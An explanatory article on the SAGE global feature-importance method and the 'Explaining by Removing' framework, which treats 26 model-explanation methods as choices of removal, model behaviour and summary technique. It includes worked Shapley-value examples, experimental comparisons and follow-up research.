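# Scott Lundberg's Work with Ian Covert and Su-In Lee on SAGE and "Explaining by Removing"

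## What does it mean to explain a model by removing features?

Computer scientists Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published two linked papers on explaining machine-learning models. The first, in 2020, introduced SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), a method that scores each input by how much it contributes to a model's accuracy over a whole dataset. The second, "Explaining by Removing" (2021), showed that 26 explanation methods, including several of the most widely used, all measure what happens when inputs are removed from a model, and that the methods differ in only three choices.

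Lundberg and Lee were both at the University of Washington when they introduced SHAP, a method for explaining one prediction at a time, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). By 2020 Lundberg was at Microsoft Research, and Covert and Lee were at the university's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering. Covert, Lundberg and Lee posted the SAGE paper, *Understanding Global Feature Contributions Through Additive Importance Measures*, on the preprint server arXiv in April 2020 and presented it at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, later that year. Their shorter workshop paper on removal, *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, followed in November. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gave the full treatment. Its first version counted 25 methods, excluding minor variants, and the final version, published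 in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2021, counted 26. Covert is first author of all the 2020 and 2021 papers, and their claims belong to the three authors jointly, not to Lundberg alone.

### Models and explanations

A machine-learning model is a function $f$ that takes a list of inputs, called features, and returns a prediction. A feature might be a patient's age or one pixel of an image. Let $X = (X_1, \dots, X_d)$ denote the $d$ features and $Y$ the quantity to predict. Capital letters denote quantities that vary from case to case, and lowercase letters denote their values in one case.

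A loss function measures how bad a prediction is. A common choice for numerical predictions is squared error, $(f(x) - y)^2$, which is zero when the prediction is exactly right and grows quickly as the prediction moves away from the true value $y$. A model's expected loss is its average loss over all the cases it might be given, and training consists largely of adjusting $f$ to reduce it.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so anyone can see what a feature does from its coefficient. Lundberg and Lee remark that a model like this is its own best explanation. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees often predict better, but even experts struggle to tell from their internal numbers why a model made a given prediction.

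A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as a single patient's diagnosis, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The two can differ a good deal, since a marker for a rare disease may decide one patient's diagnosis but hardly matter to the model's overall accuracy. Most methods of either kind produce a feature attribution, which gives each feature a numerical score for its influence. Others pick out a small set of influential features without scoring them.

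### Taking a feature away

A removal-based explanation hides a feature from the model and treats the resulting change as a measure of the feature's influence. *Explaining by Removing* identifies this approach with the method of difference, one of five methods for finding causes that the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in *A System of Logic* (1843). Mill's method compares two situations that are alike in every circumstance but one. If a phenomenon occurs in only one of them, the circumstance that differs is its effect, its cause or an indispensable part of its cause. Psychologists call the same kind of reasoning a subtractive counterfactual. For example, someone thinking about a fatal car crash might mentally remove one fact, such as the driver's choice of route, and ask whether the crash would still have happened.

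Removing features is a way to study what causes a model's output. Covert and colleagues distinguish this from what causes outcomes in the world, which is hard to establish from observational data. If hiding a patient's blood pressure changes the predicted risk, then blood pressure carries information that matters to the prediction. But the model may be a poor guide to whether lowering the patient's blood pressure would lower the actual risk.

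The link to Mill was made after the methods were developed, and few of their designers had drawn on philosophy or psychology. Covert and colleagues suggest that researchers keep arriving at removal because people reason this way about causes in general. That seems plausible, but it doesn't show that the resulting scores are right.

Mill's comparison is also difficult to apply in practice, because it needs a second situation in which the circumstance is absent, and most models do not allow for one. A function of ten inputs is undefined when given only nine. Entering a zero does not solve the problem, since a zero in the age column describes a newborn baby, not a patient of unknown age. Something has to replace the hidden value, and the resulting explanation depends on the replacement.

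One way to remove a feature is to train a new model without it. But this compares two models, and the second may use the remaining features quite differently from the first. Retraining also takes a lot of computation for any method that looks at combinations of features, because each subset of features needs its own model and $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets, which is more than a million for twenty features.

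The alternative is to keep the original model $f$ and fill in the values of the hidden features. Let $S$ be the set of features that stay visible, $\bar{S}$ the set of hidden ones, and $F(x_S)$ the prediction from the visible values alone. Covert and colleagues require that $F$ not depend on the hidden values and that it agree with $f$ when nothing is hidden. Many ways of filling in the values meet both requirements. The two that matter most for what follows both replace a single prediction with an average over many.

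Conditional removal averages the model's output over the values that the hidden features are likely to take, given the features that are still visible:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

Marginal removal averages over values from the dataset without regard to the visible features:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\right].$$

In the second formula the visible values $x_S$ stay fixed while the hidden features vary as they do across the dataset as a whole.

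Suppose a model predicts a drug dose from age and weight, and we want to hide a six-year-old's weight from it. Conditional removal averages the predicted doses over the weights that six-year-olds actually have. Marginal removal takes weights from randomly chosen patients of all ages, so some of the averaged predictions are for a six-year-old who weighs 90 kilograms. But marginal removal is easy to carry out, by copying the hidden columns from random rows of the dataset, running the model on each result and taking the mean. Conditional removal requires an estimate of how the hidden features are distributed for every possible set of visible values, which is often hard to get.

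When the features are independent, the two formulas give the same result. Lundberg and Lee relied on this in 2017, when they defined SHAP with the conditional average but approximated it with the marginal average by assuming independence. They also described a faster shortcut that runs the model once with each hidden feature set to its mean, which is exact if the features are independent and the model is linear. Marginal removal is the default in the SHAP software. However, features in real datasets are seldom independent, and researchers disagree about which average an explanation should use.

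Psychology offers some support for averaging over hidden features. According to norm theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986, people judge what is normal by thinking of a range of cases in which some features stay fixed and others vary. Covert and colleagues see a clear parallel with averaging, but add that norm theory does not specify which range of cases to use.

### Dividing the credit

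Hiding features one at a time can mislead, because the effect of hiding one feature depends on which others are still visible. If two features carry the same information, hiding either one may change nothing, while hiding both changes a great deal. Many explanation methods therefore measure the model's behaviour on many subsets of features, then use a rule to combine the results into one score per feature. Cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group achieves together, provides such rules.

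A cooperative game is a function $u$ that gives a value to every subset of a set $D$ of players. In the illustration that Covert and colleagues use, the players are employees and $u(S)$ is the profit when the group $S$ works together. For a model, the players are features, and $u(S)$ might be the prediction, or some measure of accuracy, when only the features in $S$ are visible. If player $i$ joins a group $S$, the value changes by $u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)$. This is the player's added value to that group. (Game theorists call it a marginal contribution, but it has nothing to do with marginal removal.)

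In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way of dividing the total. Let the players join one at a time, in random order, and record each player's added value at the moment of joining. A player's Shapley value is the average of that number over all possible orders. As a formula, with $d$ players,

$$\phi_i(u) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\right].$$

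The sum runs over every group $S$ that player $i$ could join, and $|S|$ is the number of players in the group. The weights follow from $i$ being equally likely to arrive first, second, third and so on. With three players, joining nobody has weight 1/3, joining just one of the others has weight 1/6 for each, and joining both has weight 1/3.

Suppose a firm has two employees. The first would make a profit of 60 alone, the second would make 40 alone, and together they make 120. The first employee adds 60 when joining first and 120 − 40 = 80 when joining second, for an average of 70. The second adds 40 when joining first and 120 − 60 = 60 when joining second, for an average of 50. These two shares add up to the total profit of 120.

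In every game, the shares sum to the difference between the value of the full group and the value of the empty one, a property called efficiency. Symmetry means that two players get equal shares if swapping one for the other never changes the value of any group. The dummy property gives a share of zero to a player who adds nothing to any group. Linearity means that if a game is a weighted sum or average of other games, each player's share is the same weighted sum or average of their shares in those games. For example, if the firm's annual profit is the sum of twelve monthly profits, an employee's share for the year is the sum of the twelve monthly shares.

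The Shapley value is the only rule that has all four properties, which is the main reason for its popularity in model explanation. However, this uniqueness applies only once the game is given, and the properties do not determine which game to use. Two people who hide features in different ways may therefore apply the formula correctly to the same model and get different scores.

Lundberg and Lee's SHAP applies the Shapley value to a single prediction. The players are the features, and the value of a subset is the model's expected prediction given only those features. The features' scores add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the model's average prediction.

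### A feature that the model does not use

A very small example is enough to show why the choice of game matters. There are three features, each equal to either +1 or −1. $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent, and each takes its two values with equal chance. $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$. The quantity to predict is $Y = X_1 + X_3$, and the model computes $f(x) = x_1 + x_3$. The value $x_2$ appears nowhere in the model's formula. Only four cases can occur, all equally likely:

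| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $y$ | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

The loss is squared error. The model is always right, so its expected loss is 0. Always predicting the average, 0, would give a squared error of 4 in half the cases and 0 in the other half, for an expected loss of 2.

Suppose $x_1$ is hidden in the first row, where the prediction is 2. Under conditional removal, the average prediction is still 2, because the visible copy $x_2 = +1$ leaves only one possible value for $x_1$. Under marginal removal, $x_1$ is +1 half the time and −1 half the time regardless of $x_2$, so the average falls to 1. Half the cases in that average combine $x_1 = -1$ with $x_2 = +1$, which never occurs in the data. In the SAGE paper, Covert and colleagues make the same point about marginal removal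 with a pair of perfectly correlated features.

The two methods also differ when $x_2$ is the only visible feature. Conditional removal gives a prediction of 1, because $x_2 = +1$ implies that $x_1 = +1$, and $x_3$ averages out to 0. Marginal removal gives 0, the same as with no features visible.

How much credit should $X_2$ receive? One could argue for none, because changing $x_2$ never changes a prediction. One could also argue for as much as $X_1$ receives, because each feature can be determined from the other and the data give no way to distinguish them. The dummy property seems to support the first answer and symmetry the second, yet the Shapley value has both properties.

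## How does SAGE measure a feature's importance to a whole model?

The two properties do not conflict, because each applies only after someone has chosen a game, and the choice settles whether $X_2$ adds anything. For SAGE, Covert and colleagues chose a game based on accuracy. The value of a set of features is its predictive power: the amount by which those features lower the model's expected loss, compared with always giving the model's average prediction. Let $f_S$ stand for the model when only the features in $S$ are visible, with conditional removal of the rest, and let $\ell$ be the loss function. Then

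$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\right],$$

where $f_\varnothing$ is the average prediction. A feature's SAGE value is its Shapley value in this game, so the SAGE values of all the features add up to the predictive power of the whole model.

In the example with three features, this gives:

| Visible features | Expected loss | Predictive power |
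|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| Any one feature, or $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_3$ with $X_1$ or $X_2$ or both | 0 | 2 |

$X_3$ adds 1 to every group it joins, so its SAGE value is 1. $X_1$ adds 1 only if it joins before $X_2$, which happens in half of the possible orders, so its SAGE value is 0.5. $X_2$ gets 0.5 for the same reason. The dummy property does not apply to $X_2$, even though the model's formula does not use it, because $X_2$ improves the predictions whenever $X_1$ is hidden.

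In the supplement to the SAGE paper, Covert and colleagues defend using conditional removal in SAGE by showing that, of all functions of the visible features, the conditional average stays closest to the original model's predictions. A worse approximation could exaggerate how much accuracy the model loses when a feature is hidden.

### Predictive power of a model and of the data

A model may fail to use information that a feature contains. Covert and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, universal predictive power, from the best predictions that anyone could make. Let $L^*(S)$ be the lowest expected loss that any function of the features in $S$ can reach, so that $L^*(\varnothing)$ is the loss of the best constant prediction. Then

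$$v(S) = L^*(\varnothing) - L^*(S).$$

If the model in the example computed $x_1$ instead of $x_1 + x_3$, it would get no predictive power from $X_3$. The universal predictive power of $X_3$ would still be 1, because a better model could use $X_3$.

The two quantities coincide if the model is optimal and the loss is squared error or cross-entropy. (Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class.) For an optimal classifier under cross-entropy, each SAGE value is a weighted average of conditional mutual information, $I(Y; X_i \mid X_S)$, which measures how much learning $X_i$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already knows $X_S$:

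$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_S\left[I(Y; X_i \mid X_S)\right],$$

where $S$ is the set of features that come before $X_i$ in a random order. In this case SAGE describes the data as well as the model, and no score can be negative. For a model that is not optimal, a feature that makes the predictions worse can have a negative score.

### From single cases to the whole dataset

SHAP divides a prediction among the features, and the same method can divide the loss on a single case. The scores show how much each feature moved the model towards or away from the right answer. Lundberg, Lee and eight colleagues had already used this variant, known as LossSHAP, to explain tree-based models. Because the Shapley value is linear, a feature's SAGE value equals its average LossSHAP score over all cases.

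In the first row of the example, where $y = 2$, the average prediction has a loss of 4 and the model has a loss of 0. LossSHAP divides the improvement of 4 into 7/6 for $X_1$, 7/6 for $X_2$ and 5/3 for $X_3$. In the second row $y = 0$, so the average prediction is already right and the scores, −1/6, −1/6 and 1/3, must sum to zero. $X_1$ gets a negative score because using it alone would change the prediction from 0, which is correct, to 1. The other two rows repeat these scores, and averaging over all four gives 0.5, 0.5 and 1 again.

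### Other ways to score accuracy

Several older methods also score features by their effect on accuracy. On the same example they disagree with SAGE and with each other:

| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Ablation (retrain without the feature) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Single-feature models | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Permutation test | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
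| Mean importance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Ablation assigns no importance to $X_1$ and $X_2$ because a model retrained without one of them can use the other. Training a separate model on each feature instead overcounts, because it gives both $X_1$ and $X_2$ full credit for the same information.

A permutation test keeps the original model, shuffles one column of the dataset and measures how much the loss rises. Shuffling $X_2$ has no effect, because the model doesn't use it. Shuffling $X_1$ gives the model a wrong value in half of the cases. Each wrong value moves the prediction by 2, for a squared error of 4, so the loss rises by 2 on average. Shuffling $X_3$ also raises the loss by 2, which is twice its SAGE value. SAGE averages the predictions over the possible values of a hidden feature before it computes the loss, whereas a permutation test computes the loss for each shuffled value and then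 averages. The test therefore measures the harm from wrong information rather than missing information. Mean importance replaces the column with its mean, which avoids the doubling here but still assigns $X_2$ an importance of zero.

A second example shows what single-feature models miss. Let $Y = X_1 X_2$, where the two features are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal chance. Neither feature alone helps predict $Y$, so single-feature models score both at 0. Together they determine $Y$, which reduces the expected loss by 1. Whichever feature is added second accounts for the whole reduction, and SAGE averages over both orders, so each feature gets 0.5. Ablation gives each feature a score of 1, for a sum of 2, which is twice the predictive power available.

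*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) extends this kind of example with a proxy, a third feature that is correlated with one of the two factors but isn't in the formula. The proxy scores zero on its own and when added to the other two. Its Shapley value is still positive because it helps when the factor it is correlated with is hidden and the other factor is visible.

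Covert and colleagues describe all of these methods as additive importance measures. Each one, in effect, approximates predictive power with a simple sum,

$$u(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_0$ is a constant. They sort the methods into three categories according to the subsets on which the approximation is good:

- Ablation, permutation tests and mean importance concern the full set of features and the sets that lack just one. In the first example, ablation with $\phi_0 = 1$ matches predictive power on those sets exactly, but it gives the empty set a value of 1 instead of 0.
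- Single-feature models and squared correlations concern the empty set and sets of one feature. In the first example, their sum for all three features is 3, when the true value is 2.
- SAGE and a few related methods take every subset into account.

No sum can match predictive power everywhere if features overlap or interact. SAGE values are the best fit in a weighted least-squares sense, with the weight

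$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

on the squared error for subset $S$. With ten features, each subset of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, and each subset of five has a weight of about 0.0014. Covert and colleagues concede that the weights are not very intuitive, but these are the only ones that produce the Shapley value and its properties. In the first example, the SAGE values still put the predictive power of $X_1$ alone at 0.5 when it is really 1.

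### The sampling algorithm

An exact calculation needs all $2^d$ subsets, so the SAGE algorithm estimates the scores from random samples:

1. Compute the model's average prediction over the dataset.
2. Pick a random case $(x, y)$ and a random order of the features. Hide all the features and record the loss of the average prediction on this case.
3. Reveal the first feature in the order. Draw $m$ sets of values for the features that are still hidden, run the model on each, average the predictions and compute the loss.
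4. Credit the revealed feature with the fall in loss since the previous step, which may be negative.
5. Reveal the next feature in the same way, and continue until all are visible.
6. Repeat from step 2 for $n$ rounds, then average each feature's credits.

Suppose a round uses the first row of the example and the order $X_3$, $X_1$, $X_2$. With conditional removal and a large $m$, the loss falls from 4 to 1, then to 0, and stays at 0. In this round, $X_3$ gets a credit of 3, $X_1$ gets 1 and $X_2$ gets 0.

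Covert and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true SAGE values as $n$, $m$ and the dataset grow, if step 3 draws from the correct conditional distribution. The variance of each estimate falls in proportion to $1/n$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many rounds. The algorithm stops when the largest standard error among the feature scores is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

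In practice, the condition about the conditional distribution does not hold. All the experiments in the SAGE paper used marginal removal with a fixed sample of rows (512 for three of the datasets). This defines a different game, whose Shapley values may differ from the SAGE values defined above. Covert and colleagues call this mismatch undesirable and encourage work to eliminate it.

### How well it worked

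The experiments covered five datasets: a Portuguese bank's telemarketing records, demand for rental bikes, German credit records, gene expression in breast cancer, and MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They ranged from 12 features for the bikes to 784 pixels for MNIST. The main test was whether the sum of a method's scores for a set of features predicts how well a new model does with only that set. Covert and colleagues drew 5,000 random subsets for each dataset (1,500 for MNIST), trained a model on each subset and computed the correlation:

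| Method | Bank | Bikes | Credit | Breast cancer | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.9937 | 0.9815 | 0.9565 | 0.8611 | 0.4868 |
| Permutation test | 0.9918 | 0.9798 | 0.9571 | 0.8581 | 0.4855 |
| Single-feature models | 0.9666 | 0.9587 | 0.9542 | 0.8718 | 0.4865 |
| Ablation | 0.9779 | 0.9651 | 0.2621 | −0.0371 | −0.4536 |

SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets, but never by more than 0.002. Permutation tests did slightly better on the credit data, and single-feature models did better on breast cancer. Ablation failed on the datasets with many features, where retraining without one gene or pixel barely changes performance. On MNIST, even the best method's summed scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in performance. The results support SAGE over ablation but give little reason to prefer it to a permutation test, which takes much less computation.

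SAGE showed a clearer benefit in other tests. On MNIST, models trained on the pixels that SAGE ranked highest were more accurate than those trained on any other method's top pixels, although single-feature models were better at finding useless pixels. On the bank data, Covert and colleagues computed SAGE values on versions of the test set with one feature wrongly encoded. When the month was off by one, its SAGE value fell well below its value on clean data. Recording call durations in seconds or hours instead of minutes also produced a visible change. Detecting errors this way requires the true outcomes for the new data, because SAGE values depend on the loss.

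The algorithm was also far faster than computing LossSHAP for many cases and averaging the results, which took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations. That factor roughly matches the size of the dataset. The comparison required each local explanation to converge separately, and Covert and colleagues acknowledge that a looser requirement would narrow the gap. But the local explanations would then be too noisy to use on their own.

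Covert and colleagues compare 15 methods on five properties in a table, and rate SAGE as only partly satisfactory on two of them, its handling of missing features and the amount of computation it requires. In the accompanying text, they describe SAGE more favorably, as the only method that satisfies every property.

Some reviewers were unconvinced by *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, according to the reviews NeurIPS (2020) published. The first reviewer saw little novelty beyond SHAP, asked for error bars and found no significant improvement over permutation tests. The second praised the method but asked for uncertainty estimates and synthetic data with known answers. The fourth accepted the theory but considered the datasets trivial and objected that the paper left out boosted trees, the most popular type of model for tabular data.

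The final version uses boosted trees for the bank, bike and credit data and shows 95% confidence intervals on the SAGE charts, but it has no synthetic data. The complaint about novelty is partly fair, since the Shapley value and LossSHAP already existed. The new parts were the direct estimate of the global scores, the link to mutual information and the common framework for older methods. The complaint about small improvements still applies to the published correlations.

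### Estimating SAGE since 2020

Covert, Lundberg and Lee's *SAGE* software still offers marginal removal and random orders as the simplest choice. Users can approximate conditional removal by training a surrogate model, which learns to reproduce the original model's outputs when some features are hidden. They can also hide features in groups, which reduces the number of subsets.

*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) describes an R package that computes both marginal and conditional SAGE. For conditional removal, it can draw hidden values from a normal distribution or from a type of random forest that also handles categories. In simulations, its marginal SAGE scores closely matched those of two Python packages, one of which is the original SAGE software. On the bike data, however, the original software produced a different pattern from the other two, and Burk and colleagues do not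 explain why. The comparison used the original software's regression-based estimator, which in principle should give the same results as using random orders.

Burk and colleagues also left out the original confidence intervals because "their coverage is unclear". Coverage is how often an interval contains the true value, and a 95% interval should have a coverage of 0.95. The original intervals shrink towards zero width as the algorithm runs longer on the same data, so they cannot fully reflect the uncertainty due to a limited dataset.

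Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, derives intervals meant to account for this under conditional removal. The method uses one part of the data to estimate how the features depend on one another and the rest to compute scores. It also corrects a bias in step 3 of the algorithm, where an average of $m$ predictions is noisy and squaring its error inflates the loss. Gnasso splits the draws into two independent halves and multiplies their errors, which removes the inflation.

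The first simulation had 500 cases and five independent features, and coverage over 100 repetitions was between 0.91 and 0.96. But when two features had a correlation of 0.9, their coverage fell to 0.73 and 0.68, and more data did not fix this. Gnasso recommends scoring such features as a group. The results apply to a special case of SAGE in which the quantity to predict is the model's own output, so they do not establish coverage for scores based on real outcomes.

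When SAGE is used to learn about the data and not just about one model, the model's own errors are another source of inaccuracy. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap between a trained model's SAGE values and those of the best possible model comes mainly from excess risk, the amount by which the trained model's expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable. For flexible models, excess risk typically shrinks more slowly than the error from a finite test set.

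Training several models and averaging their predictions reduces the gap, because the combined model is better. Averaging the models' SAGE values instead leaves each model's excess risk in place. Paillard and colleagues compared the two methods on a synthetic problem with 5 relevant features out of 20, using random forests and neural networks and 100 random seeds. Explaining the combined model gave more accurate scores and separated relevant from irrelevant features better. Permutation tests benefit less from combining models, because they run the same model on the original and shuffled data, so the excess risk cancels out.

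Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ran the kind of test the second NeurIPS reviewer had asked for, using data whose true Shapley values they could calculate. They compared two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees and an elastic net, a type of linear model. Tabular foundation models are pretrained networks that take a table of labelled examples as input and make predictions without further training. For the SAGE part of the study, they used ten features, six of them irrelevant, and ran 50 repetitions of each combination of two training set sizes (200 and 1,000 cases), three levels of correlation and four types of formula.

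When the formula was nonlinear, the rank correlation between estimated and true scores for the four other features averaged 0.80 and 0.81 for the foundation models, 0.79 to 0.82 for boosted trees and −0.04 for the elastic net. When the formula included products of features, the correlation averaged 0.74 and 0.72 for the foundation models, 0.59 to 0.70 for boosted trees and −0.01 for the elastic net. The elastic net's failure fits the theory of Paillard and colleagues, since a linear model cannot represent these formulas and so has a large excess risk. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen caution against reading much into small differences among the stronger models. They also drew the hidden features from their true distribution, which is unknown for real data, so the study did not test the hardest step of conditional SAGE, which is estimating that distribution.

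## How do three choices describe 26 explanation methods?

*Explaining by Removing* describes each explanation method by three choices: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and which summary technique turns the measurements into an explanation. SAGE, for example, uses conditional removal, the loss over a dataset and the Shapley value. Changing one of these choices and keeping the other two gives a different method. Many existing methods are related in this way, although the original papers often made the connections hard to see.

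### A mathematical object for each choice

The removal choice replaces the model $f$ with a subset function $F(x, S)$, which takes a case $x$ and a set $S$ of visible features. The requirement that hidden values have no effect then becomes a formal condition:

$$F(x, S) = F(x', S) \quad \text{whenever } x_S = x'_S.$$

This condition allows the shorter notation $F(x_S)$. Covert and colleagues found 14 approaches to removal in the literature. Besides conditional and marginal removal, the approaches include setting hidden features to zero or another default, drawing each hidden feature independently of the others, filling in part of an image with a generative model, and training a separate model for each subset.

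The choice of behaviour turns $F$ into a cooperative game $u$. Three of the six behaviours in the paper are:

| Behaviour | Game |
|---|---|
| One prediction | $u(S) = F(x_S)$ |
| Loss on one prediction | $u(S) = -\ell(F(x_S), y)$ |
| Loss over the dataset | $u(S) = -\mathbb{E}[\ell(F(X_S), Y)]$ |

The minus signs ensure that informative features raise the value. The last game differs from SAGE's predictive power only by a constant, which cancels when one value is subtracted from another. The remaining behaviours are variations on the loss, such as measuring it against the model's own prediction from all features instead of the true outcome. In principle, $u$ could also track a single unit inside a neural network, or any other function that accepts missing inputs.

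A game usually has far too many values to show a user. The summary technique is a function $E$ that reduces $u$ to either $d$ scores or one subset of influential features. The paper lists eight techniques, which require very different numbers of values. With 12 features, removing each one in turn requires 13 values of $u$, including the value of the full set, while an exact Shapley calculation requires all 4,096.

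### Methods as combinations

Several methods in the table below were designed for images. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records the change in the prediction. RISE covers many random sets of pixels, then scores each pixel by the average prediction over the images in which it stayed visible. Meaningful Perturbations searches for a small region where blurring sharply lowers the predicted probability. LIME, which also works on text and tables, hides random sets of features, fits a simple additive model to the resulting predictions, and uses that model's coefficients as the scores. KernelSHAP is a practical algorithm for approximating SHAP.

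| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Conditional or marginal | One prediction | Shapley value |
| KernelSHAP | Marginal | One prediction | Shapley value |
| SAGE | Conditional | Loss over the dataset | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Marginal | Loss over the dataset | Remove one feature |
| Occlusion | Zeros | One prediction | Remove one feature |
| RISE | Zeros | One prediction | Mean when included |
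| LIME (images) | Default values | One prediction | Additive model |
| Meaningful Perturbations | Blurring | One prediction | Low-value subset |

Some methods differ in only one of the three choices. SHAP with conditional removal differs from SAGE only in the model behaviour it explains, and from KernelSHAP only in how it removes features. Occlusion and RISE differ only in the summary technique. So do Meaningful Perturbations and its successor, Extremal Perturbations, which looks for a region of fixed size that keeps the prediction high when the rest of the image is blurred.

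The workshop paper by Covert and colleagues adds that every unused combination of the three choices is a viable new method, so the framework can be used to generate methods as well as classify existing ones. However, the framework gives no reason to expect a given combination to be useful.

Fitting a method into the framework sometimes means changing it slightly. Under the framework's formulas, a permutation test averages the predictions before computing the loss, as SAGE does. In the earlier example with a copied feature, this change would lower the test's score for $X_1$ from 2 to 1.

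L2X and REAL-X, two methods for selecting features, make the same three choices but produce different explanations because they train their surrogate models differently. L2X trains its surrogate together with the model that selects the features, so the selection itself can carry information about the hidden values. REAL-X avoids this by training its surrogate on subsets drawn independently of the input.

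### Incomplete removal

Two of the 14 approaches don't meet the definition of a subset function. One is blurring, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The blurred region still depends on the original pixels, so two images that differ only in the "hidden" region can produce different predictions. Blurring erases fine detail but leaves large shapes, such as a mountain, recognisable.

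The other is LIME's treatment of tabular data. When LIME removes a categorical feature, it draws a replacement from the feature's other values. If the feature is whether a patient smokes, removing it always turns a smoker into a non-smoker and a non-smoker into a smoker, so the replacement reveals the original value. For a continuous feature, LIME by default divides the range into bins and draws the replacement from a different bin, which also gives some information about the original value.

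Covert and colleagues still count these methods among the 26 because they are meant to remove information. Here, the definition mainly helps readers avoid misinterpreting the scores. In the smoking example, LIME measures the effect of reversing a fact, which may be much larger than the effect of not knowing it.

### LIME and the weighting of subsets

Every method in the framework defines a cooperative game, including those whose designers never mentioned game theory. This makes it possible to compare summary techniques by applying them to the same game. LIME's technique is the most flexible. It approximates the game with a simple sum, $g(S) = b_0 + \sum_{i \in S} b_i$, and chooses the coefficients to minimise

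$$\Omega(b_1, \dots, b_d) + \sum_{S} \pi(S)\left[u(S) - g(S)\right]^2,$$

where $\pi(S)$ is the weight on subset $S$ and $\Omega$ is a regularization penalty, often one that sets many coefficients to zero. Without the penalty, four weightings give familiar scores.

An example shows how they differ. A model multiplies three independent features, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and all three are +1 in the case being explained. The prediction is 1 if all three are visible. If any is hidden, conditional removal gives an average prediction of 0.

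| Weight $\pi(S)$ | Resulting score | Score of each feature in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if $\lvert S\rvert \ge d-1$, otherwise 0 | Effect of removing the feature from the full set | 1 |
| 1 if $\lvert S\rvert \le 1$, otherwise 0 | Effect of adding the feature to the empty set | 0 |
| 1 for every subset | Banzhaf value | 1/4 |
| $\dfrac{d-1}{\binom{d}{\lvert S\rvert}\lvert S\rvert(d-\lvert S\rvert)}$ | Shapley value | 1/3 |

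The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting power. It is a player's added value averaged over all the groups that the player could join, with equal weight on each group:

$$\psi_i(u) = 2^{1-d} \sum_{S \,:\, i \notin S} \left[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\right].$$

In the example, a feature can join four groups but adds 1 to only one of them. The Shapley value puts more weight on very small and very large groups. Its formula in the table is infinite for the empty and full sets, which forces the additive model to fit both exactly. As a result, the three Shapley values add up to 1, the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction, while the Banzhaf values add up to only 3/4.

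The Banzhaf value has a different advantage. If two features are merged into one, the new feature's Banzhaf value is the sum of the original two. In the example, merging two features with Banzhaf values of 1/4 each gives a feature with a value of 1/2. The merged feature's Shapley value is also 1/2, but the Shapley values of the two separate features add up to 2/3. Covert and colleagues accept that either property may be preferable, depending on the use.

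RISE's summary technique averages $u(S)$ over the subsets that contain a feature. The Banzhaf value also subtracts the average over the subsets that do not contain it. If a model always predicts 0.8, every feature gets a RISE score of 0.8 and a Banzhaf value of 0.

Lundberg and Lee had already connected LIME's additive model to the Shapley value in 2017, and mathematicians had derived the Banzhaf weighting in 1992. The new part was recognising that LIME's template covers all four scores. LIME as people normally run it does not necessarily produce any of them. Its original weighting favours inputs similar to the one being explained and, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, does not satisfy the Shapley properties.

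Selecting a subset of features can also be described in game-theoretic terms, as assigning every feature the same amount, possibly zero, and finding a group whose value minus the total assigned to its features is as large, or as small, as possible.

### The case for the Shapley value

Covert and colleagues argue that the Shapley value gives the most complete summary of a game because it divides up the full value and accounts for how features interact. Removing one feature at a time can miss correlated features, as ablation did in the earlier example. Selecting a subset does not show how much each selected feature matters, and the result depends on settings such as the size penalty. It may also pick one feature from a correlated group and omit the rest.

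These are good reasons to prefer the Shapley value when completeness is the goal. But Covert and colleagues concede that, even with fast approximations, Shapley methods are considerably slower than the fastest alternatives, especially when they cannot use the model's internal structure. They also acknowledge that the Shapley value may need to be modified to reflect causal relationships among the features.

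The scores can also be hard to understand. Covert and colleagues cite a user study in which people were less likely to understand SHAP's charts than simpler explanations. They also cite psychological research in which people were more satisfied with explanations that gave fewer causes. A short list of features may therefore serve a non-technical user better than a complete set of scores.

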